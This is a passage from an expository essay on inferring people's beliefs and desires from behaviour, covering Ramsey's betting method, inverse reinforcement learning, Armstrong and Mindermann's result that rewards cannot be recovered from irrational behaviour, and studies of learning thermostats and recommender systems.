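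This supplies the number q that the coffee cup example lacked, but it requires a strong assumption about rationality. If she overweights small chances, or simply dislikes gambling, the method will attribute to her beliefs or desires she does not have. It also presupposes some of her beliefs, since she must understand the bets and trust the experimenter to pay. Philosophers have questioned whether any event is neutral, and Edward Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a theorem that avoids that requirement. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript, Ramsey dropped the psychological reading of his probabilities and treated them instead as a condition of consistency on the theory that people maximise expected utility. That is reasonable for a theory of probability, but a designer needs the psychological reading because she wants to know what her customer actually believes.

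Everyday behaviour also contains few of the comparisons that Ramsey's method needs. Ramsey could choose which bets to offer, but a kitchen device can record only the choices a person happens to make at breakfast.

### Different beliefs behind the same bets

Even if a person is perfectly consistent and answers every question about bets, more than one combination of beliefs and desires can fit her answers. Several theorems descended from Ramsey's work seem to rule this out, because they derive a single set of probabilities from a person's choices. But Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-dependent utilities* that those probabilities depend on which outcomes the observer treats as constant, meaning worth the same to the person whatever else happens.

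Their example, simplified here, involves two currencies and an uncertain exchange rate. At the end of the year, a euro will be worth either $1 or $2. A trader is indifferent between a bet that pays $10 if the euro is worth $1 and a bet that pays $10 if it is worth $2. An observer who treats the value of dollars as constant concludes that she thinks the two rates are equally likely. But $10 buys ten euros at the $1 rate and only five at the $2 rate. An observer who treats the value of euros as constant concludes that she thinks the $2 rate is twice as likely, because a prize half the size in euros attracts her just as much. Both accounts predict all her bets on these two rates equally well.

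An expected utility calculation multiplies the probability of each state of the world by the value of the prize in that state. An observer can infer only these products from a person's choices. The observer could therefore double the value in one state, halve that state's probability, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 without changing any prediction. This is called the problem of state-dependent utility.

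This hardly matters for a cup of coffee, which is worth much the same to most people whatever the exchange rate, but it matters more when an outcome changes the person's own situation. Consider two travellers who would each pay up to about $40 to insure a $400 ticket against illness. One thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of falling ill, and values money the same whether she is ill or well. The other correctly puts the chance at 4 per cent, but a dollar is worth about 2.7 times as much to her when she is ill and can't work. An assistant could watch both of them buy insurance for years and see no difference. But if it told them that the chance was 4 per cent, the first would pay no more than $16, while the second would still pay $40. An assistant that wrongly assumes a customer is overestimating the risk may talk her out of insurance that she has good reason to buy.

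### Assuming that people make sense

Donald Davidson ran experiments on Ramsey's method in the 1950s. In one that he later described, people faced the same set of choices over several sessions. Their choices became steadily more consistent, even though they received no feedback. He concluded that making choices alters later choices, so a long series of bets changes the person it is supposed to measure.

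In Davidson's theory of interpretation, a listener has to work out a speaker's beliefs and the meaning of his words together. In his example, a companion watches a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" for what others call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible. Davidson generalises this reasoning in his principle of charity, by which an interpreter has to assume that other people are largely consistent and largely right about what is in front of them. He thought that if we could find no sense in most of what a creature did and said, we would have no reason to credit it with beliefs at all.

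Applying charity to the cup means setting q close to 1 whenever the cup holds coffee and the woman can see and smell it. This is usually right, but Davidson's argument is about a person's beliefs as a whole, and an assistant usually needs to know about one of them. Sam, for example, can be wrong about what is on his spoon even if nearly all his other beliefs are true.

Daniel Dennett proposed a method of prediction that he called the intentional stance. The observer treats a person, animal or machine as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its position and history, and what it ought to want, given its needs. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires in light of those beliefs. Someone who has never seen a chess program's code can predict many of its moves by asking what a good player would do. Dennett held that if this strategy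 predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires.

The stance works less well when people make mistakes. Dennett discusses a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives back 11 cents instead of 13. He may have subtracted wrongly, or he may think that a quarter is worth 23 cents. Dennett accepted that there may be no fact about exactly which false belief explains such an error. The stance also works poorly for desires that a person should not have, on any sensible view of her needs. When Ruth is scrolling on her phone at 12:40 a.m., it would attribute to her a desire for sleep and wrongly predict that she is about to put the phone down.

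Charity and the intentional stance both rely on an assumption about rationality to infer what behaviour alone does not determine. Later formal results about irrational agents confirm that no amount of observed behaviour can replace such an assumption. How well the assumption fits a given person and task is an empirical question, and psychologists have studied how people apply it to each other.

### How people read a stranger's path

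Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wants a book and thinks the library is open. But he may be almost sure it is closed and need the book badly enough to try anyway. If he is already carrying a book due tomorrow, he probably knows the library is closed and is heading for the drop box. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum call inferring his beliefs and desires "fundamentally ill-posed" because many combinations of the two fit the same walk.

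They nevertheless found that people give orderly answers to such questions. In their experiment, participants watched an animated student leave his office to find lunch on a campus with two parking spots for three food trucks: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although that truck never appeared on the screen.

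Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give the fullest analysis. Sixteen people rated the student's liking for each truck and his initial belief about the far spot, in scenarios with different buildings, trucks, starting points and paths. The team compared the ratings with a model of a nearly rational student. He sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, pays a small cost for each step and usually takes the best available action. The model then works backwards from the path:

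P(beliefs, desires | path) ∝ P(path | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The model therefore scores each combination of beliefs and desires as a whole. The team also tested simpler models, with these correlations between model and average human rating over 73 scenarios (1 would be a perfect match):

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
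| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving out false beliefs made the model worse at matching people's judgements about desires too, as the coffee cup example suggests. The last row is less favourable to the theory. A crude rule based on which way the student moved, with ten weights fitted to the data, matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model, although its predictions fell mostly into two clumps. The full model's match on desires came almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario. Within a type, its finer predictions were not clearly related to people's answers. The 2011 paper reports similar correlations, 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, but apparently from the same sixteen people, so it does not independently confirm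 the results.

A second experiment, with 176 people recruited online, is stronger evidence. Participants knew which of three food carts the walker preferred but could not see the carts, so they had to use his path to work out where the carts were. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.46 to 0.63 for the simpler models.

These figures measure agreement between a model and human observers. The student was a shape on a screen with no desires, so the experiments show how people infer desires but not how often they are right. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may assume rationality in settings where others don't plan well. They also left five scenarios out of the 2017 analysis because no combination of beliefs and desires made the student's path rational. In the 2011 paper, such scenarios account for most of the model's largest errors.

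The participants also had much more information than the student's movements. The experimenters explained beforehand how the displays worked and what the student could and could not see, and his field of view was marked on the screen at every step. Participants could not have inferred that he was hoping for a Mexican truck without knowing that one existed. They also brought knowledge of their own, such as that hungry people rarely walk round a building for no reason. With Harold, the useful clues are the day of the week and the book under his arm, but they help only someone who knows about opening hours and due dates. People read each other well in such cases largely because they share this background knowledge, which a sensor does not supply.

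An experiment with real preferences shows that shared background can also be wrong. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people choose between two ways of dividing payoffs between themselves and another player, while other participants predicted their choices. A person who takes 3 points each over 4 for herself and 1 for the other player may be generous, or may feel guilty about being ahead. Another choice can separate these motives. If the options are 3 points each or 3 for herself and 5 for the other player, a generous person picks the second, while someone who mainly dislikes unequal payoffs picks the first. Stanley and colleagues therefore drew games at random from all 625 possible with payoffs from 1 to 5.

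The predictors behaved much like Bayesian observers who started with a view of people in general and revised it after each choice. They correctly assumed that most people care far more about their own payoff than a stranger's. But they also expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, when the choosers minded being ahead more. An AI system that took its prior from what people assume about each other would start with the same mistake. It could correct this by observing people's choices only if those choices varied enough to distinguish one motive from another.

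## Modelling how a person turns desires into actions

Even an assistant that knew everything a person believed would need a model of how that person gets from wanting something to doing it, because people follow habits, give in to temptation and press the wrong button. Machine-learning researchers study this step as part of inverse reinforcement learning, which represents desires as numbers. The representation is crude, but researchers have used it to prove some things about what an observer can and can't learn about a person's desires from behaviour.

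### Working backwards from behaviour to rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. A programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Training then produces a policy, which specifies what the machine does in every situation. For chess, the obvious rewards are 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A reward function for scrambling an egg is much harder to write. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked in the opposite direction, starting with the behaviour of an agent that already acts well and looking for reward functions that would explain it.

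Inferring a person's rewards is useful when circumstances change; otherwise, an observer could just copy the person's behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), which surveys this research and a parallel tradition in economics, gives the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for economists to learn the effect of a lower one directly from past sales. Instead, they estimated what car buyers wanted, then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off. Similarly, an assistant needs to infer its user's desires because it has to help in situations the user has not faced before.

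Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but many reward functions could still explain it. If every action earns zero, every policy is optimal, so a reward function of zeros fits any behaviour. They proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. They offered this as a heuristic. Behaviour alone can't justify it, because someone who slightly prefers tea may order it as regularly as someone who can't stand coffee.

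Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated harmless ambiguities from troublesome ones. Adding 5 to every reward, or doubling every reward, leaves the person's ranking of the options unchanged, so an assistant can ignore the difference. Other ambiguities cause trouble when the environment changes. Suppose a driver crosses a bridge on nine mornings out of ten because it leads to the motorway. An observer could explain this equally well by supposing that the driver likes the bridge. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always construct such an explanation by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. When the motorway closes, the real driver goes another way, but the fitted reward function still predicts nine crossings out of ten.

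An observer can often remove this second kind of ambiguity by watching the same person in several environments. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the person's rewards up to a constant. The proof relies on assumptions about how the person chooses, and without such assumptions there are far more unknowns than data. In a toy world with two situations and two actions, their formula gives 11 unknown numbers for a person's rewards, beliefs and patience, while a complete description of the person's behaviour contains only 2 numbers.

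### Noisy rationality

Consider a student who watches videos on eight evenings out of ten and studies on the other two. If she always chose the better option, she would have to value the two exactly equally, which is hard to believe given how lopsided her choices are. The usual solution is to assume noisy rationality, meaning that she picks better options more often but not every time. If u is the value of an option to her, then

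P(option) ∝ exp(β × u)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is very large she almost always picks the best option. For two options, the formula becomes

ln(P(videos) / P(study)) = β × (u(videos) − u(study))

The student watches videos four times as often as she studies. With β = 1, videos must therefore be worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to her than study. A β of 2 would halve the gap, but any positive β implies that she values videos more than study.

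Machine-learning researchers usually treat the noise as error. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the person always picks what is best for her at that moment, but that the observer can't see her passing moods and circumstances. Both interpretations predict identical behaviour, but they differ in what an app should do. If her two evenings of study were errors, a helpful app would have suggested a video, but if she had reasons the app couldn't detect, such as a friend offering to explain the homework, it should have left her alone.

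Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to whole routes. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh and estimated how the drivers weighed road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips not used in training, their model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8 per cent of the distance on average, against 72.4 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. An older version of noisy rationality, which applies the formula at each junction instead of to the whole route, reached 77.3 per cent.

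Google has since used inverse reinforcement learning to recommend routes in Google Maps, with data from 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report that this improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Driving suits the method well because most drivers know where they want to go and few choose a route against their better judgement.

### Other explanations of the same evenings

Temptation is a larger problem for the student. Videos are fun straight away, whereas studying helps her weeks later, in the exam. Suppose an evening of study is worth 3 to her and an evening of videos 2.39, but when deciding, she counts delayed benefits at a third of their value. Study then counts as 1 and videos as 2.39. The gap is 1.39 again, so she watches videos on eight evenings out of ten, although study is worth more to her.

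Noisy rationality and this discounting are both examples of a planner, the process by which a person's rewards become a policy. Other planners fit her evenings too:

| How she chooses | Value of study | Value of videos | Evenings of videos, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the better option | 0 | 1.39 | 8 |
| Same, but counts delayed benefits at a third | 3 | 2.39 | 8 |
| Usually picks the worse option | 1.39 | 0 | 8 |
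| Out of habit, whatever the options are worth | anything | anything | 8 |

Records of a thousand more evenings of the same kind would give us no reason to prefer any of these rows over the others. The third looks absurd because of what we already think about people, but nothing in her record is evidence against it.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which contains all her rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if the planner turns the reward function into the policy she follows.

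They then make the observer's task as easy as they can. The observer knows how the environment works and the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have not come up. It can already predict every action, so it would learn nothing by watching her further. It only has to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof defines a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it is given, as in the last row of the table. The student's behaviour is therefore consistent with a consuming passion for tax law that never affects anything she does. Watching the bridge driver in another town would help to show what he wants, but the same remedy can fail here, because a suitable planner also exists for whatever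 the person does in the other town.

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly an assistant could do if it acted on the wrong reward function. They measure this by regret, the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one. They borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with corrupted reward signals. The bound implies that, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

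A choice between two buttons shows where the half comes from. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the worst mistake is to press a button worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a loss of 2. An assistant that tosses a coin makes that mistake half the time, so its average loss in the worst case is 1, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller loss. The bound is for the worst case over every possible reward function, including the tax-law enthusiast's, so it doesn't estimate how well an assistant would do with ordinary people. It does show that an assistant that assumes nothing about planners has no protection against the worst cases.

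### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more original argument is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, fails for planners and rewards. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three useless explanations of a person's behaviour are among the simplest:

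- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual policy regardless. Every reward is zero.
- She wants exactly what she does. Each action she takes earns 1, everything else earns 0, and she always picks the highest immediate reward.
- She hates everything she does. Each action she takes earns −1, everything else earns 0, and she always picks the lowest immediate reward.

Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the person's policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the policy. Each of the three pairs needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the simplest a compatible pair can be.

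A sensible explanation has to contain much more, because it must specify when the person errs and by how much. One experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include such differences, along with answers to questions on which people disagree. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about which choice in a well-known gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. None of this can be determined from the policy alone, so the sensible pair needs extra information and a longer program.

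Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its exact opposite. Reversing the sign of every reward in the right reward function, and having the right planner reverse the signs again before it acts, leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program only slightly longer. But an assistant that maximised the reversed rewards would aim for whatever the person least wants.

The strength of this argument depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be enormous. Someone could even invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but they offer no precise test of what is reasonable. They conjecture that sensible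 pairs are more complex than useless ones. In the reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where it appeared, one referee objected to a draft because, if the fixed amount is large, a huge number of other pairs are about as simple as the useless ones. The referee still thought that the central claim probably held. Another complained that the paper had no human data, and that existing methods perform well enough even though they can't recover the true reward.

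The sign reversal holds up best against these doubts, since two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length in any language that programmers use. The second referee's point is fair for taxi routes, where people mostly need good predictions, but it is weaker for an assistant that has to decide whether to help the student watch videos or help her stop.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that defends the paper, explains why predicting behaviour accurately is not enough. If somebody proposed that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts, no experiment could tell the two theories apart. This would make no practical difference, because an engineer could build the same satellite using either. But two explanations of behaviour that predict the same actions can imply opposite ways of helping the person. A comment below the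 post gives an example. An AI might conclude that a woman doesn't really want the coffee she drinks every day and that drinking it is a mistake. By the same method, it might conclude that she really wants heroin, since she would seek more if she tried it, and that her mistake is never having tried it.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They say an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a desire or a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. They argue that people must already share some of them, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

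Looking inside an agent might help show which desire led to an action. An appendix gives the example of Alice, who has a strong hand at poker but faces a confident bet from Bob. She calls, so they will compare hands and the better one will win the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and have judged from his manner that he will beat her. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could see whether it used the odds or Bob's manner. But the reader would need to know what the program's variables stand for, and nobody has equivalent labels for the parts of a human brain.

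### Building in known biases

Psychology is one source of normative assumptions, as it has documented many biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences and biases together. The biases included short planning horizons and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overweight immediate rewards that makes people abandon their plans when temptation is close.

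In the student's case, an observer might watch ten further evenings on which study pays off at once because there is a quiz at nine o'clock. A student who values study less will still study with probability 0.2. One who discounts delayed benefits now values study at 3 and the alternative at 2.39, so she studies with probability 0.65. If the student studies on six of the ten evenings, that record is about 43 times as probable if she discounts delayed benefits as it is if she values study less. An observer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now be fairly sure that delay affects her choices.

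She may care less about benefits that come later, and the quiz evenings don't show that this is an error. If she does, the discount belongs in her reward function, and on a normal evening she wants videos more. The method counts discounting as a mistake because the researchers listed it as one. Most people would probably agree with them about homework, but not about a woman of ninety who would rather have a good dinner tonight than save the money.

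Assuming the wrong bias can lead to large errors in the desires an observer infers. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared observers who knew what kind of bias a simulated person had with observers who always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a short-sighted agent heads for a reward at the bottom because the reward at the top is too far away for it to consider. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

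An observer that knows a person's bias may learn more from that person than from a perfect chooser. Someone who always picks the best option shows which one it is but not how much better it is than the others, whereas a noisily rational person's mistakes show how close the options are in value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar contrast in people who are still discovering what they like, such as a film fan trying out genres. If the observer assumes only that the fan's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can work out her favourite genre, but no method can guarantee good estimates of how much she values the others. If it also knows that her choices are settling into noisy rationality, it can recover those values from how often she picks each genre, once it fixes a baseline for the scale.

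Sometimes a designer can supply the missing assumption by pointing to behaviour that is clearly bad. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies several imperfect demonstrators and finds that their behaviour still fits useless reward functions, such as one that rewards everything equally. It proposes choosing the reward function that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known, or assumed, to be much worse. This would rule out the reversed rewards, under which the bad policy would look good. But somebody has to judge that the baseline is bad, which is easy when a driving robot crashes but harder when the question is how a student should spend an evening, because people disagree about what counts as a bad one.

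### Learning the biases from data

Listing biases by hand is slow, and the list will never be complete. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself from demonstrations on many similar tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann, who call this a promising first try, describe a flexible planner that begins as noisily rational and then adapts to fit a systematically irrational agent. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, summarise the work as concluding that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. The first theorem would lead one to expect this difficulty, because a planner that can take any form can fit any reward function. The result therefore depends heavily on where the planner starts and on what keeps it close to that starting point.

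Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest resource rationality as a better starting point. This is the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. A shopper who buys the first decent kettle she sees may be choosing sensibly, given the time and effort it would take to compare forty. This assumption rules out many possible planners, and the reason for making it doesn't depend on any particular person's desires. Armstrong and Mindermann think the approach would be extremely hard to carry out. They also object to a version that explains biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced, because it assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

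### How far a wrong model misleads

Every model of human planning will be wrong somewhere, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors about what people want. Hong and colleagues proved that, in any setting with a continuous range of actions, a person's behaviour can differ arbitrarily little from the model and the inferred reward function can still be wrong by more than half the largest possible distance. In the case they construct, the person deviates from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to record, which is very unlikely in practice.

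The encouraging result also requires, roughly, that once a rising reward has made an action less likely, a further rise never makes it more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them more likely to choose vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the average gap between the person's behaviour and the model. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, although a simple navigation problem can violate it.

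They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumes near-perfect flying is badly wrong about them. As the team mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the model, the error in the inferred position fell steadily.

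This is good evidence that better models of people are worth building. However, Hong and colleagues assume from the start that a single reward function fits the data best, and so set aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The gap in their theorem is also hard to measure outside a laboratory, because it is the difference between what the model predicts from a person's true rewards and what she actually does. If study really is worth 3 to the student and videos 2.39, noisy rationality predicts that she will watch videos on about 35 per cent of evenings, but she watches them on 80 per cent. A researcher could discover this large error only by knowing what study is worth to her, as the Lunar Lander experimenters knew where they had put the landing pad.

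*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when an observer is wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper buys the more expensive of two products because she had no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits, a robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, under her true rewards, of the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot learns the opposite of what she wants. The paper also finds that some mistakes about the options do much less damage than others, so a designer who is unsure of the options could deliberately err in a safer direction.

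### Asking a language model to supply the assumptions

Large language models are another source of normative assumptions. Their training text contains many people explaining themselves and each other, in novels, advice columns and complaints about flatmates. A model trained on this text doesn't start by treating all possible planners as equally likely. Given the student's record, it would probably suggest that she finds it hard to put her phone down and wishes she studied more, and it would be very unlikely to suggest that she hates everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that people must share assumptions to infer one another's desires, and a language model could have learned those assumptions from its training text.

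This is compatible with their theorems, since the assumptions come from other people's judgements and not from the student's behaviour. Personal agents already work this way to some extent, because their language models interpret the user's messages and habits. I think this is the most practical of the proposals, but little direct evidence supports it.

*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) tests whether a language model can learn a decision maker's preferences from their choices in a series of budget problems and recommend choices in new ones. The decision maker follows a standard economic model of disappointment aversion, in which outcomes that fall short of expectations carry extra weight. The language model learned the preferences reliably in some regions of the problem and persistently failed in others. An assistant that gives financial advice would need to determine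 which kind of region its user was in.

The study assumes that choices reveal preferences, so it can't show whether a language model has the right normative assumptions. A model could score perfectly by extrapolating from the choices, without having to assess whether any of them was a mistake. A test of the full proposal would need people who sometimes act against their own wishes, and an independent way to find out what those wishes are.

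The borrowed assumptions are also likely to be wrong for some users. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A language model trained mostly on text from one culture may apply the wrong conventions to people from another. Shared assumptions can be mistaken even within one culture. For example, the players in Stanley and colleagues' experiment wrongly expected other people to mind being behind more than being ahead.

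A longer record will not necessarily correct the mistake either. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, study AI systems that read a person's diaries and messages, and show that a passive history need not identify which action the person would prefer. Their main example is a diarist who enjoys meals with two missionaries, attends their church and is considering baptism. A language model could read the warmth in these entries as a wish to join, but further entries about pleasant meals would fit that reading no better than they would fit a diarist who simply liked the missionaries' company.

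## How users must behave to be read: Søraker and Brey's argument

Adaptive systems rely mostly on behaviour that nobody meant as a message. A user who wants such a system to infer her desires correctly can repeat herself, exaggerate, keep to a routine, or avoid actions that it would misinterpret. In *Ambient Intelligence and Problems with Inferring Desires from Behaviour* (2007), Søraker and Brey predicted that ambient intelligence would push people to behave this way, and urged designers to consider the effects before building it.

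### The argument

In outline, it goes like this:

1. A user-adaptive device works well only if it can reliably tell what people want from their natural behaviour.
2. Behaviour alone is not a reliable guide to desires, as the coffee cup shows.
3. The device will therefore work well only for people who act in ways that make their desires evident and predictable.
4. People will want such devices to work, so they will change how they act.
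5. The device's responses can reinforce the new behaviour until people carry it into situations where no device is present.

Søraker and Brey compare this to training a pet. A dog learns to sit if its owner uses the same word each time, says it clearly and rewards the result. The owner's behaviour has to be "discrete, predictable and overt", and hints don't work. They thought ambient devices were unlikely to be more intelligent than most pets, so people would have to treat the devices in a similar way.

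If Søraker and Brey are right, ambient intelligence partly defeats its own purpose. It was supposed to free people from the discrete, unnatural actions that a keyboard requires. Users would have to perform such actions again, but without a manual listing the ones the system recognises.

Søraker and Brey say that these devices presuppose behaviourism, but their argument requires only the weaker claim that a device often has too little evidence to infer what its user wants. Users may change their behaviour when a device guesses badly, but they can also put up with the mistakes, switch the device off or buy one that asks what they want. The move from the third step of the argument to the fourth is therefore a prediction about how people will respond, and later studies of thermostats, music players and video feeds are relevant to it.

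The fifth step of Søraker and Brey's argument draws on behaviourism, which they say remains influential as an account of how rewards and punishments change behaviour. A device that lights up, chimes or vibrates when a user behaves in a way it can read may train her, much as she trains it. Søraker and Brey thought this could make the behaviour "more entrenched, instinctive". They were most concerned about children, on whom conditioning may work particularly well.

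Søraker and Brey admit that other technologies shape behaviour too. Watching television only requires people to sit fairly still, though the consequences are serious if this contributes to obesity. But an adaptive device needs particular actions as its input, and its makers intend it to be part of everyday life.

Søraker and Brey conclude that designers should pay attention to what behaviour a device requires and how strongly it reinforces that behaviour. They single out devices that need users to adapt to them, that work best for one person, that depend on the habits of one culture, or that are hard to configure by hand. They do not claim that ambient intelligence must lead to unwanted behaviour, or that it is always wrong for a device to foster a habit. They mention in a footnote that someone could object in principle, on the grounds that the devices reduce autonomy or impose their designers'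 values, but they do not pursue this.

### Living with a thermostat that learns

The Nest thermostat, which went on sale in the United States in October 2011, was an early test of these ideas in ordinary homes. It was the first mass-market thermostat in the country to use machine learning, and it cost $249, when a programmable thermostat cost about $30 to $40. It learned a schedule from people's adjustments and switched to an energy-saving setting after its motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours.

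Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had bought a Nest thermostat. Ten also kept diaries for three weeks. One man was happy with his Nest in February 2012 but was thinking of removing it by August. His pregnant daughter had come to stay, and the family had turned the temperature down because she disliked hot weather. The thermostat added the change to its schedule as if they would want it every day, and he complained that "we don't live by the clock".

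Turning down the thermostat was a very discrete and overt action. It showed what the family wanted that evening, but not whether they would still want it after the daughter had gone home. Clear signals are therefore not enough when the right response also depends on why someone gave them.

Several users changed their behaviour. One had enjoyed constantly adjusting the temperature in the first week, until he saw that the resulting schedule was "all over the map". He erased it and then made no more than three changes a day, so that the thermostat would learn only sensible ones. Another user, working at home, noticed that the house had reached about 80°F because the thermostat had registered him as out. He switched that feature off, but for the next six hours he still walked past the sensor once an hour to make sure it detected him.

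Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours or liked a constant temperature. Eight others found that it did not learn well. People who adjusted the temperature as their circumstances changed tended to have more trouble. This closely fits Søraker and Brey's argument, since the device worked best for people who were already predictable.

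The best reply is that these were faults in one early product. The Nest had no easy way to mark a change as temporary, and it ignored guests, humidity and sunshine. Yang and Newman suggest letting users flag exceptions, which would have helped the man with the visiting daughter. But they doubt that people always know at the time whether a change is exceptional, and argue that more sensors and better models would still leave gaps. Their participants were also mostly men with technical skills and good incomes, who may have been more willing than most people to work around a gadget's faults.

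### Performing for the algorithm

Recommendation systems give people a more obvious reason to adapt, because almost everything they do there can affect what the system offers next. Researchers use the term "strategization" for changing one's behaviour towards an algorithm to shape what it does later.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for it with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random throughout, so nothing the participants did affected which songs it chose.

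The experimenters varied only what they told people. They promised half the participants personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. They gave the rest no such information.

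On average, people used likes and dislikes on 11.7 songs if they thought these counted most, and on 6.4 songs if they thought listening time did. The paper's summary gives the ratio as 1.9, but the ratio of these averages is closer to 1.8. People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who did not, and skipped more songs within five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to supply more information.

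Participants in an experiment sometimes do what they think the experimenter wants, and being told that likes matter is close to being asked for them. Cen and colleagues give several reasons why this can't be the main explanation:

- Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, which gave no hint about how to behave. The promise of recommendations still changed all the kinds of behaviour that the team measured.
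- It increased clicks on buttons such as pause, which nobody had told participants the study was tracking.
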